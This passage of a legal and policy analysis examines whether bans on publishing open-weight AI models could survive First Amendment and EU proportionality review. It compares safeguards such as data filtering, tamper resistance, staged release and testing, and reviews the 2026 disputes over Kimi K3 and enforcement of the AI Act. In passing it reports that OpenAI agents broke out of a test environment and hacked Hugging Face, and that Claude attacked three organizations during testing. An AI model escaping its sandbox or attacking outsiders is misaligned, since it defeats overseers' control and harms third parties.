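A delay is clearly less restrictive than a permanent ban, and it protects as well as a ban until it ends. After that, its value depends on how many vulnerabilities defenders fixed in the meantime. If officials tracked how many known flaws organizations repaired during several staged releases, they could show a court how long a delay needed to be, or that no realistic delay was long enough. If weights are speech, a mandatory delay would itself be a prior restraint, so its length would matter in court too.

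Some researchers would permanently restrict access to a model's most dangerous abilities. *ABC-Bench* points to proposals under which the public would get a model without those abilities, while accredited scientists could use the full version after an identity check. New training methods make this more practical. One concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can then remove, so a single training run produces both versions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that a developer could instead start with a model trained on filtered data and add the missing material back for trusted users at reasonable cost, though doing the same would be expensive for an attacker.

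The developer would have to host the full version rather than hand out its weights, because a single dishonest scientist could otherwise publish them. This keeps much of the benefit of openness, but unaccredited researchers get a less useful model, and someone has to decide who is accredited. If a government official decides, the licensing cases would require clear standards and a way to appeal.

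### What a developer could propose

A developer could offer to combine several safeguards: filtering the biology text, training the model to resist tampering, running a worst-case test and hosting the model for three months before publishing its weights. The government would then have to prove that the whole package was less effective than a ban, and evidence about each part separately would not be enough. On biology, it would struggle to prove this today if the model reasons no better than existing open-weight ones. On hacking, Moonshot's figures give the government a much better case, although a long hosted period might weaken it.

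Under intermediate scrutiny, even a convincing set of safer-release measures might not defeat a ban, because under *TikTok* the government may choose a stricter measure as long as it is not substantially broader than necessary. The best evidence so far is for filtering biology text from training data, and it comes from small models tested on proxy questions.

| Alternative | What it reduces | What it leaves | Strength of the evidence | Can a failure be reversed? |
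|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing cyberattack data | Success on Moonshot's hacking tasks, from 90.5% to 81% | Most of the hacking ability, which comes with programming skill | One direct comparison on a leading open-weight model | No |
| Filtering biology text | Knowledge of dangerous facts, even after much fine-tuning | The ability to use documents that someone supplies | Good, but from small models and harmless substitute questions | No |
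| Suppressing knowledge during training | The ease of restoring filtered knowledge, by a factor of more than 20 | Probably the same problem with supplied documents | One early result, on medical knowledge | No |
| Tamper-resistance training on a finished model | Casual misuse, and some use of supplied documents | Most abilities, for anyone able to fine-tune the model | Good evidence that it is weak on its own | No |
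| Worst-case fine-tuning test | The chance of publishing a dangerous model by mistake | Whatever testers miss or later tools make possible | A careful study of gpt-oss, but results age quickly | Only before publication |
| Hosting first, weights later | Harm from flaws that defenders fix in time | Every ability, once the weights are out | Several examples, little measurement | Only during the hosted period |
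| Full version for vetted users only | Public access to the most dangerous abilities | Misuse by vetted users, and a weaker model for everyone else | Mostly proposals and early techniques | Yes for the hosted version, no for the public weights |

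## The 2026 dispute over limits on open-weight models

In July 2026, American officials began to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models, and most of the US technology industry objected. The dispute drew attention to measures that let developers publish weights and put the burden on others, such as companies that host models or sell chips. A developer challenging a ban could offer any of these measures, or a safer release, as a less restrictive alternative.

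### Kimi K3 and the copying allegations

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model rattled Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

Until then, the White House had favored open release. Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, recalled in August 2025 that Washington had debated banning open-weight models a year earlier. He suggested that the United States should export them instead, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

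The officials' first complaint about K3 was that Moonshot had copied American work. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction foreign developers for "stealing from our great companies", by which he meant distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Kratsios then accused Moonshot of using distillation to build K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

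In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) doubted that Moonshot had time to copy Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5 had been back online for only about two weeks when K3 appeared. That is a good objection to the claim about Fable, but Moonshot could still have learned from older American models. Masnick also rejected the word "theft" because the American companies had trained their own models on other people's writing.

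A court would care more about which harm a ban was meant to prevent, because a less restrictive alternative only has to serve that purpose. If the purpose was to stop copying, the government could penalize the copying itself, and a ban that also covered honestly trained models would be far too broad. If the purpose was to stop people from using models in attacks, whether Moonshot had copied anyone would not matter.

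### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

On July 24, technology companies published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, which is reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Speculation about such restrictions was growing that week, according to Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 initial signatories, and Lawfare later reported more than 230. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading AI lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

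Many of the signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers. But the list also includes the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI, which have less to gain.

The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified copies that are hard to trace, but opposes a prohibition. It argues that defenders need models as good as the ones attackers use, that many outside researchers can find flaws one company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories asked the government to fund computing power and shared evaluation tools, and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that testers find dangerous, and their warning against "premature restrictions"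 does not rule out later ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous abilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train the model in secret, so publishing weights hardly affects that risk.

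His second fear was misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, for which he thought open weights might well be riskier than closed models. But he argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a strong argument against the ban that officials were reportedly considering, but it does not apply to a ban on publishing weights, which would at least aim to limit the supply of open models.

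Amodei proposed three measures instead: keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. He worried, for example, that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even if everything went well. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

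In his headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes [open-weight models] good". The accusation has some basis, because the best of these models come from China and the first two of Amodei's measures would make them worse. Anthropic has also published no open-weight models, so it would gain from weaker free competitors. But slowing a foreign developer is legally very different from forbidding an American one to publish. Only the third measure could restrict publication, and only if models that failed its tests had to stay private. Amodei did not say whether they should. If he thinks they should, he favours limiting the release of dangerous models, though not of open weights in general.

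### What the government had done by December

No general ban followed. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. The executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation, and American businesses could still use Chinese models.

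Members of Congress proposed limits on the government's own purchase and use of AI models. A House bill introduced on October 1 would stop federal agencies from buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or any software built on those models. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and seven other Chinese companies. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation or merging, so that a contractor could not avoid the ban just by renaming a model.

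These bills would be easy to defend under the First Amendment, since the government would mostly be choosing its own software and everyone else could still publish and download the weights. But they would not stop attackers. Their main effect outside government might be indirect. Zhou expects companies selling to federal agencies may rely less on Chinese models in general.

On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened scrutiny of chip sales to data centres abroad that rent out computing power with a new rule, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia and some other countries must identify who is using their chips. The department also added licence requirements for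 chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion.

On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower the cost of AI across many sectors (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Lower cost is a serious policy argument but a weak constitutional one, because the First Amendment does not protect businesses from higher software costs.

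### Measures that regulate someone else

The main alternatives to a ban would burden different people and would each miss some misuse.

| Measure | Who carries the burden | Misuse it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for companies that host models | Cloud companies and their customers | People who run models on their own machines or use a foreign host |
| Penalties for harmful use | The person who misuses a model | Attackers who are anonymous, abroad or indifferent to punishment |
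| Chip controls | Chip sellers, foreign data centres and Chinese developers | Use of weights that are already public, and of models trained on other chips |
| Action against distillation | Developers who copy, and some honest API customers | Models that owe nothing to copying |
| Antitrust safe harbour with scheduled releases | Labs that accept the bargain | Models from every other developer |
| Mandatory safety testing | Developers of the most capable models | Foreign releases, and dangers the testers overlook |

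Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. This works surprisingly well for the largest open-weight models. Even with each of its 2.8 trillion weights compressed to half a byte, Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has, so most users must rent computers from a company. That company could check who they are or watch for attacks. This advantage will shrink as smaller models improve, and a foreign intelligence service can already buy its own machines.

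Lawfare mentions a tougher proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If model outputs count as speech, such a law would face a problem under *Smith v. California* (1959). In that case, the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require proof that he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers facing that risk would stock only books they had inspected. A cloud company that might be liable for anything a customer did would probably drop the models. Liability for ignoring a known attacker would burden speech much less. Monitoring customers would also take away the privacy that draws many users to open weights.

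A developer could argue that the government should enforce existing criminal laws and leave publication alone. Hacking and making biological weapons are already federal crimes, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) that the "normal method of deterring unlawful conduct" is to punish the person who engages in it. This argument is reasonable for fraud and ordinary hacking, at least where police can reach the offender. It is weak for an attack that could kill thousands of people, because punishment cannot undo the attack and may not deter attackers who expect to die. The government could prove that penalties are inadequate for such attacks without new research on models.

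*Export controls at other points.* Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers can no longer control published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because factories make them in limited numbers and nobody can copy them like a file, but they are hard to trace. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese firms with computing power, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

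Controls on the open models themselves would be much less effective. Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

Private companies have already taken some steps against distillation. Zhou describes safeguards that Anthropic announced in October, including limits on how customers can edit past conversations and software that detects bulk copying. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported that copiers could extract 90 to 99 percent less of its models' reasoning. It admitted that the measures could disrupt legitimate users. David Sacks, a prominent adviser on AI policy, suggested that such defences might reduce the need for the government to intervene. The milder alternative in *Ashcroft* also depended on private people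 installing software. But Anthropic's figures measure how much text copiers obtained and are weak evidence of how good the copiers' models became. Copiers can also switch to an American company with weaker protections.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an antitrust safe harbour for the leading labs, which want to cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The plan would hardly burden speech because it would be voluntary. But it is an odd substitute for a ban, since it would increase the number of open-weight models. The institute mainly argues for replacing Chinese models with independently tested American ones, but a person who wanted a dangerous model could keep using a Chinese one.

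*Testing.* In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes the same mandatory safety testing for Chinese models as for any others. Of all these measures, testing comes closest to serving the purpose of a ban, because it separates dangerous models from harmless ones. But a US agency cannot make Moonshot submit a model before publishing it in Beijing. The agency could stop American companies from hosting an untested model, but again, people could still download it. Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thought agreement was possible on biological weapons, since China has as much to fear from them.

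A court would let a developer combine these measures. Hosts could stop many casual attackers, and chip controls would slow the strongest foreign developers. The measures would not stop capable attackers who run downloaded weights on private machines and do not fear punishment. A government defending a ban under strict scrutiny would have to base its case on such attackers and show that the ban would keep them from getting the weights.

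### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether a ban would do that depends on what else the attacker can download. According to a Lawfare essay, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure.

The essay refers to an attack on Hugging Face that July by several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. It predicts that open-weight models will soon be capable of similar hacking. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release in July, so if the institute's estimate held, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. An open-weight match for the stronger model would take longer.

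The estimate predates both Kimi K3.1 Pro and the latest closed models, so the gap could now be shorter or longer.

A gap of this size limits what an American ban on publication could achieve. If a US company wants to publish a model as good as the best closed ones, and a Chinese company will publish an equivalent six months later, a ban keeps that capability from the public for six months at most. If the American model is only as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the ban achieves nothing, because attackers can already download K3.1 Pro. This would probably be true of many American releases, since Chinese developers currently lead in open weights. The ban would matter most for a company that wanted to publish something close to its best model, which the leading American companies have little commercial reason to do.

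In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress stated that export controls imposed by only one country are generally less effective when the item is widely available from foreign sources. It still allowed such controls to protect specific national security interests.

### What a delay is worth

Supporters of limits reply that a delay has value even if the ability eventually spreads. They have a good case in cybersecurity, where a six-month gap would give defenders far longer to find and fix flaws than the 12 days between Moonshot's hosted launch of K3.1 Pro and the promised release of its weights. Defenders would get the same head start with each new generation of models, though it helps only if they use it.

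In biology, a few months would help much less. Amodei thinks defending against a pandemic takes several years even in the best case, and his example of that is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash programme for Covid vaccines. A six-month delay could still save lives if other safeguards, such as the screening of DNA orders, improved in the meantime.

Just Security objects more generally that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI, though it accepts that they may gain time and complicate an adversary's path. That is probably right, but a government that wants to prevent attacks needs time for defenders, whether or not its companies lead. The objection is therefore stronger against limits meant to win a race with China than against limits meant to reduce misuse.

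Chip controls might gain about as much time as a ban on American releases, without stopping any American from publishing. Moonshot usually publishes a major model every six months, and it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The extra six months is within the four to seven months that a US publication ban could gain at best.

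The comparison is rough. The company made the forecast itself and assumed a complete cut-off, which the November rule may not achieve. The interval between one company's releases also differs from the gap between open and closed models. Chip controls would not stop an American company from publishing its best model, so the government could argue that it needs both measures, as Breyer argued about filters and age checks in *Ashcroft*. Under the majority's answer to Breyer, the government would have to show that chip controls leave a serious danger that only a ban on publication can reduce.

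### Whether an agency could act without Congress

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. Part of the difficulty is legal. Thorlin attributes the government's limited options to a series of Supreme Court rulings. Some of these rulings concern free speech, and others restrict what an agency may do under statutes that Congress wrote for different purposes.

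In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which he had also used against TikTok in 2020. Hunton's *Special Analysis* explains that the justices split over the "major questions doctrine", which requires "clear congressional authorization" for certain executive actions of great importance. They wrote seven opinions and disagreed even about whether the doctrine exists, so lawyers can't predict exactly how it would apply to AI. Still, an agency that used an old statute to stop companies from publishing AI models would invite a challenge under the doctrine. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

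Sanctions on a Chinese developer would fit the emergency statute better than tariffs did, because it expressly lets the president block business with foreign companies. But Congress excluded "information or informational materials" from that power, whatever their format, and two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Sanctions could probably stop Americans from paying Moonshot for access to its API. Whether they could stop anyone from downloading free weights would depend on whether weights are informational materials. Lawyers disagree about a similar question under the First Amendment, but a developer could win under the statute without a court having to decide the constitutional question.

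The Entity List is an even worse fit, because it restricts what people may send to a listed company. Listing a lab would cut it off from American chips and software, but a person who downloads a file from the lab sends it almost nothing. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to the list in 2025. It also says this would in effect have barred US companies from using the labs' models without a licence, which seems too strong.

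The obstacle to limiting American developers' open-weight releases is the Commerce Department's own export regulations, which generally don't cover published technology. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the January 2025 rule used the existing definition of "published" for its exemption, so a model's coverage could depend on its licence terms. The definition requires that people be free to redistribute the material, so a cautious developer that forbade redistribution might have needed an export licence, while one that let anyone copy the weights would not. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* says the exemption exists because nobody can contain weights after publication. That explains why officials would not try to control later copies, but it doesn't justify leaving the first publication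 uncontrolled.

The department could rewrite its regulations, and its order against Anthropic's hosted models suggests that it interprets its powers broadly. Mayer Brown warned that if the department may treat AI models themselves as controlled technology, the precedent could affect far more than one or two developers. No court has ruled on that interpretation.

Officials can therefore do a lot with their existing powers, including restricting chips and probably sanctioning foreign companies. A general limit on publishing weights would be much safer legally with a new statute, which could also include the safeguards that the licensing cases require. The bills that Tang and Zhou describe deal with government purchasing, chips and remote computing, and none would stop an American company from publishing a model.

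## Necessity and precaution in European and trade law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model. American officials have no comparable statute. A developer who challenged such a measure in court would not have to show that model weights are speech, because EU law also limits restrictions on ordinary business. Every restriction must be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose, necessary and not excessive.

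Necessity is the European counterpart of the least restrictive means requirement. If two measures would both serve the purpose, the authorities must choose the one that burdens people less. An American developer usually can't defeat a release limit by pointing to a milder alternative unless a judge accepts that weights are speech. A European developer can in principle do so without that finding, but European judges often leave legislators so much discretion that the argument fails.

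### The hormone ban

In March 1988, the governments of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned farmers from giving certain hormones to livestock. Many consumers were anxious about the hormones, and differing national rules on them hampered trade in meat. Several drug manufacturers and their trade federation, Fedesa, challenged the ban, citing scientific evidence that the five hormones at issue were safe.

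The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), usually called *Fedesa*, wrote that where several suitable measures exist, "recourse must be had to the least onerous". The court then weakened this rule considerably by saying that, because farm policy involves political choices, it would overturn a measure only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim.

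The manufacturers had argued that a ban would create a dangerous black market and would be impossible to enforce, because the natural hormones in all meat can hide the banned ones in a test. The judges answered that inspectors had other methods, and that a partial ban would require expensive controls that might not work either. The manufacturers also proposed giving consumers information and advice as a milder alternative. The judges held that the governments were entitled to conclude that information and labels would not protect health or remove barriers to trade.

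Nobody had to compare the measures using data, whereas the American government had to in *Playboy*. The manufacturers also lost partly because their alternative addressed the wrong purpose. A label might reassure a worried shopper, but it does not address one country banning meat that its neighbour allows. A developer who proposes safer releases in place of a ban would need to check that they serve every purpose the legislators gave.

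The Court later applied the same loose review outside farming. In *British American Tobacco* (2002), it upheld EU cigarette rules, including large health warnings, because they too required political choices and complex assessments. The AI Act probably belongs in the same category, so a developer would have little hope of overturning it. A Commission decision against a particular model would be easier to challenge. Judges would still defer to the Commission on technical matters, but they would check whether it had examined the evidence carefully and explained its choice.

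### How fundamental rights tighten the test

Whether weights are speech still matters in Europe because it affects how closely judges review restrictions on them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression in Article 11, scientific research in Article 13 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. Under Article 52(1), a law may limit these rights only if the limit respects their essence, is necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serves a general interest or protects the rights of others.

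The Court of Justice has given authorities wide latitude to restrict business, but it was much stricter in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), where it struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep records of almost everyone's communications. The judges reasoned that legislators have less discretion when they interfere seriously with a fundamental right, in that case privacy. A court that saw publishing model weights as expression could apply the same reasoning to limits on releasing them.

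The right to research might help some developers more than the right to expression. American lawyers have had to argue about whether anyone can read a set of weights, but a European university that publishes a model so that others can study it is doing research in a fairly ordinary sense. A company that publishes weights to win customers would find it harder to argue that it is doing research. Neither would have an absolute right, since Article 52(1) also applies to research.

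### Antibiotics and uncertain risks

Proportionality alone does not determine how certain a regulator must be that a danger exists. European judges addressed that question in a case about animal feed.

Farmers had long added small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drugs and pass the resistance on to humans, leaving doctors unable to treat some dangerous infections. In December 1998, the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, banned four of these additives, although nobody had proved the link. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, sued.

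The EU's own experts partly supported Pfizer. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that Denmark had already banned virginiamycin in feed on its territory, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health there and thought the Danish data did not justify the ban. Denmark itself conceded in its report that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use that class of antibiotics.

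The Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) under the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk without conclusive evidence that it is real. But the court ruled out "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" and required as thorough a scientific assessment as possible, by independent experts, of the harm's likelihood and severity. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), authorities also may not aim for "zero risk".

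The Council could depart from its experts' advice only if it gave reasons of at least comparable scientific quality. Segnana defends this division of labour, arguing that scientists can describe a risk but politically accountable bodies should decide whether society accepts it. That argument is persuasive for animal feed but less so where a restriction affects expression, because free-speech rights exist partly to protect people from a majority that considers their speech too risky.

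Two parts of the judgment would help a regulator who wanted to limit open weights. The judges considered it important that antibiotic resistance is "virtually irreversible", and publishing a model's weights is too. They also said that authorities need not wait for the harm to occur, since precaution would then have no purpose. NTIA's 2024 report raised the same difficulty with waiting. Under *Pfizer*, a regulator could not act on speculation about what a model might do, but it could act on good tests of the model's abilities, such as the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, without showing that anyone had used the model in an attack.

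On the same day, the judges decided a similar case brought by the drug company Alpharma. The Council had banned Alpharma's product, bacitracin zinc, without asking the scientific committee about it. The judges accepted this because the Council already had research on related antibiotics and could treat drugs used in both animals and humans as a group. By analogy, the Commission might restrict a new model based on tests of similar ones. The analogy is risky, though, because two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in capability. Developers who had filtered dangerous biology out of their training data would have a good argument that tests of unfiltered models are weak evidence about theirs.

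A developer could also lose a great deal before the final judgment. In 1999, the president of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the antibiotic bans while the cases continued. The court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) summarizes the reason: "economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health". The final judgments came more than three years later. Judge Davis reached a similar result in the American gun-file case, but he was weighing a free speech claim rather than lost sales.

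### What the AI Act requires of open models

The AI Act treats open models more leniently than closed ones in some respects. *Article 53* in the European Commission's text of the Act exempts developers of open models from two duties to document the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. A developer that posts weights but forbids commercial use would probably not qualify. Open Future's *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions* describes a separate exemption in Article 54, which exempts foreign developers of open models from appointing a representative in the EU.

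Neither exemption applies if the model poses a "systemic risk". *Article 3* in the European Commission's text defines this as a risk that comes from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU, and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American export rule of January 2025. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists the further duties of developers of these models.

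| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

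This division of duties is sensible because publishing the weights lets outsiders learn some of what the documents would have contained, but it does not make a dangerous model safer.

The EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to get approval before publishing a model, so it avoids most of the problems that American courts have with licensing speech. The duty to mitigate systemic risk could still keep some weights private. If a developer's own tests showed that anyone could easily remove the safeguards and use the model to make a biological weapon, the developer would find it hard to publish the weights and still claim to have mitigated the risk.

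### From dialogue to recall

If a developer's own measures are not enough, the Commission can step in. *Article 93* in the European Commission's text lets it ask a developer, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the text calls this a "request", a developer that refuses risks a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

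Under Article 93, the Commission may request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The article doesn't repeat this condition for restriction, withdrawal and recall, which is odd because those measures are harsher. Proportionality should fill the gap, since the Commission would have trouble persuading a court that a recall was necessary if its evidence was too weak to justify requesting mitigation.

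Before requesting any of these measures, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. American officials instead stopped access to Fable 5 first and accepted Anthropic's security commitments 18 days later.

The dialogue is optional, so the Commission could go straight to a restriction, but a developer could then argue that the Commission had never tried an obvious milder measure. Developers also have the right to be heard. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product safety. Under that regulation, a business normally has at least ten working days to respond before officials act, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes.

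A dialogue is most useful before publication, because a developer that has already released its weights has very little left to offer.

### What a recall means for copied weights

The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and not for the models inside them. This gap remains in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which includes the 2026 amendments. A recall is any measure meant to have a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled.

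None of this fits a downloaded file very well. A person who sends weights back can keep a copy, and the developer can't disable a model on somebody else's computer. A recall could still require the developer to delete its own download page, ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove copies, and tell known business users to stop using the model. The definition covers measures that aim at these results, whether or not they achieve them, so a measure that left many copies in circulation could still count as a recall.

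A recall would mostly affect European companies that obey the law, though. They would switch to another model, while an attacker would keep the file. Amodei made the same objection to banning American businesses from using Chinese models. This weakness might not make a recall unlawful, since the manufacturers in *Fedesa* argued that the hormone ban was unenforceable and lost. But the judges in that case could point to other ways of detecting the hormones, whereas inspectors have no comparable way to find weights on a private computer.

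A restriction would be far more effective before publication, but the Commission may not yet have power over the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. If they do not, and a company publishes a model's weights on its first day on the market, the Commission gains authority over the model at about the time a recall stops being effective.

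Staged releases reduce this problem. Once a company offers a hosted version in the EU, the model is on the market while the weights are still private. The Commission could then restrict the publication of the weights and leave the hosted version available, which would also be the milder measure.

The Commission would have to act quickly, because Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on Friday, October 23, and promised the weights by November 4. If the Commission had notified Moonshot that day, a hearing period of ten working days would have ended on November 6. The 2019 regulation allows officials to skip the hearing in urgent cases, and an imminent release of dangerous weights would probably count as urgent. The Commission would still need evidence that the model was dangerous, and gathering it could easily take longer than 12 days.

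### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, a small number for testing models from a worldwide industry.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 developers received requests but that the Commission did not publish the list, so outsiders can't tell how many release open weights.

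The Commission's public statements have been tougher than its actions. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about the OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude had also attacked three organizations during its own tests.

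In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagreed over whether the Act applied, because the models had been in testing. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information.

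The first serious test of the Act therefore concerns closed models that escaped from their developers' tests, not weights a developer chose to publish. It could still matter for open weights, because if the Commission establishes that the Act covers risks during internal testing, it would have a basis for examining an open-weight model before release.

### The level of protection a government chooses

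To decide whether a milder alternative is good enough, a judge must first know how much protection it has to provide. A trade dispute over old tyres shows how important this is.

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new tread. They have a short lifespan, and discarded tyres collect water where mosquitoes that carry dengue and malaria can breed. The European Communities complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Brazil could have managed its waste better instead. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the WTO's Appellate Body held that an alternative counts only if it achieves the level of protection the country has chosen. Brazil had chosen to reduce the risk as far as possible, and better disposal would still have left it with more waste tyres than the ban. Brazil lost the case anyway, partly because it had exempted tyres from neighbouring countries.

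In *Ashcroft*, the US government had to prove that filters would protect children less well than the Child Online Protection Act (COPA). This meant comparing filters with the law's actual performance, including its failures. Judge Reed later counted COPA's weak enforcement and its failure to reach foreign websites against it. Under the WTO's approach, a government can instead set a target level of protection and reject any alternative that doesn't meet it.

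The target a government chooses can decide a case even when the evidence is the same. If the government wants to prevent any release that raises the best hacking score among open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro passes on Moonshot's own test because DeepSeek's model scored higher. Removing the cyberattack data was then a sufficient safeguard, and the developer wins. If the government instead wants no open-weight model that can take control of well-protected software, K3.1 Pro fails badly with its 81 percent success rate, and the developer loses. Every other safeguard that leaves a model good at programming would also fail.

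A government could abuse this freedom by choosing a target that only a ban could meet. EU law provides some protection against this, since *Pfizer* rules out a target of zero risk. In *Hartlauer* (2009), the Court of Justice also held that a restriction is suitable only if it pursues its aim consistently. The Commission would therefore struggle to defend restricting a French model while leaving an equally capable Chinese one on the European market. Judges should also ask whether the ban itself would meet the target. If it would not, because foreign copies would remain available, it is unfair to reject a safeguard for missing the same target.

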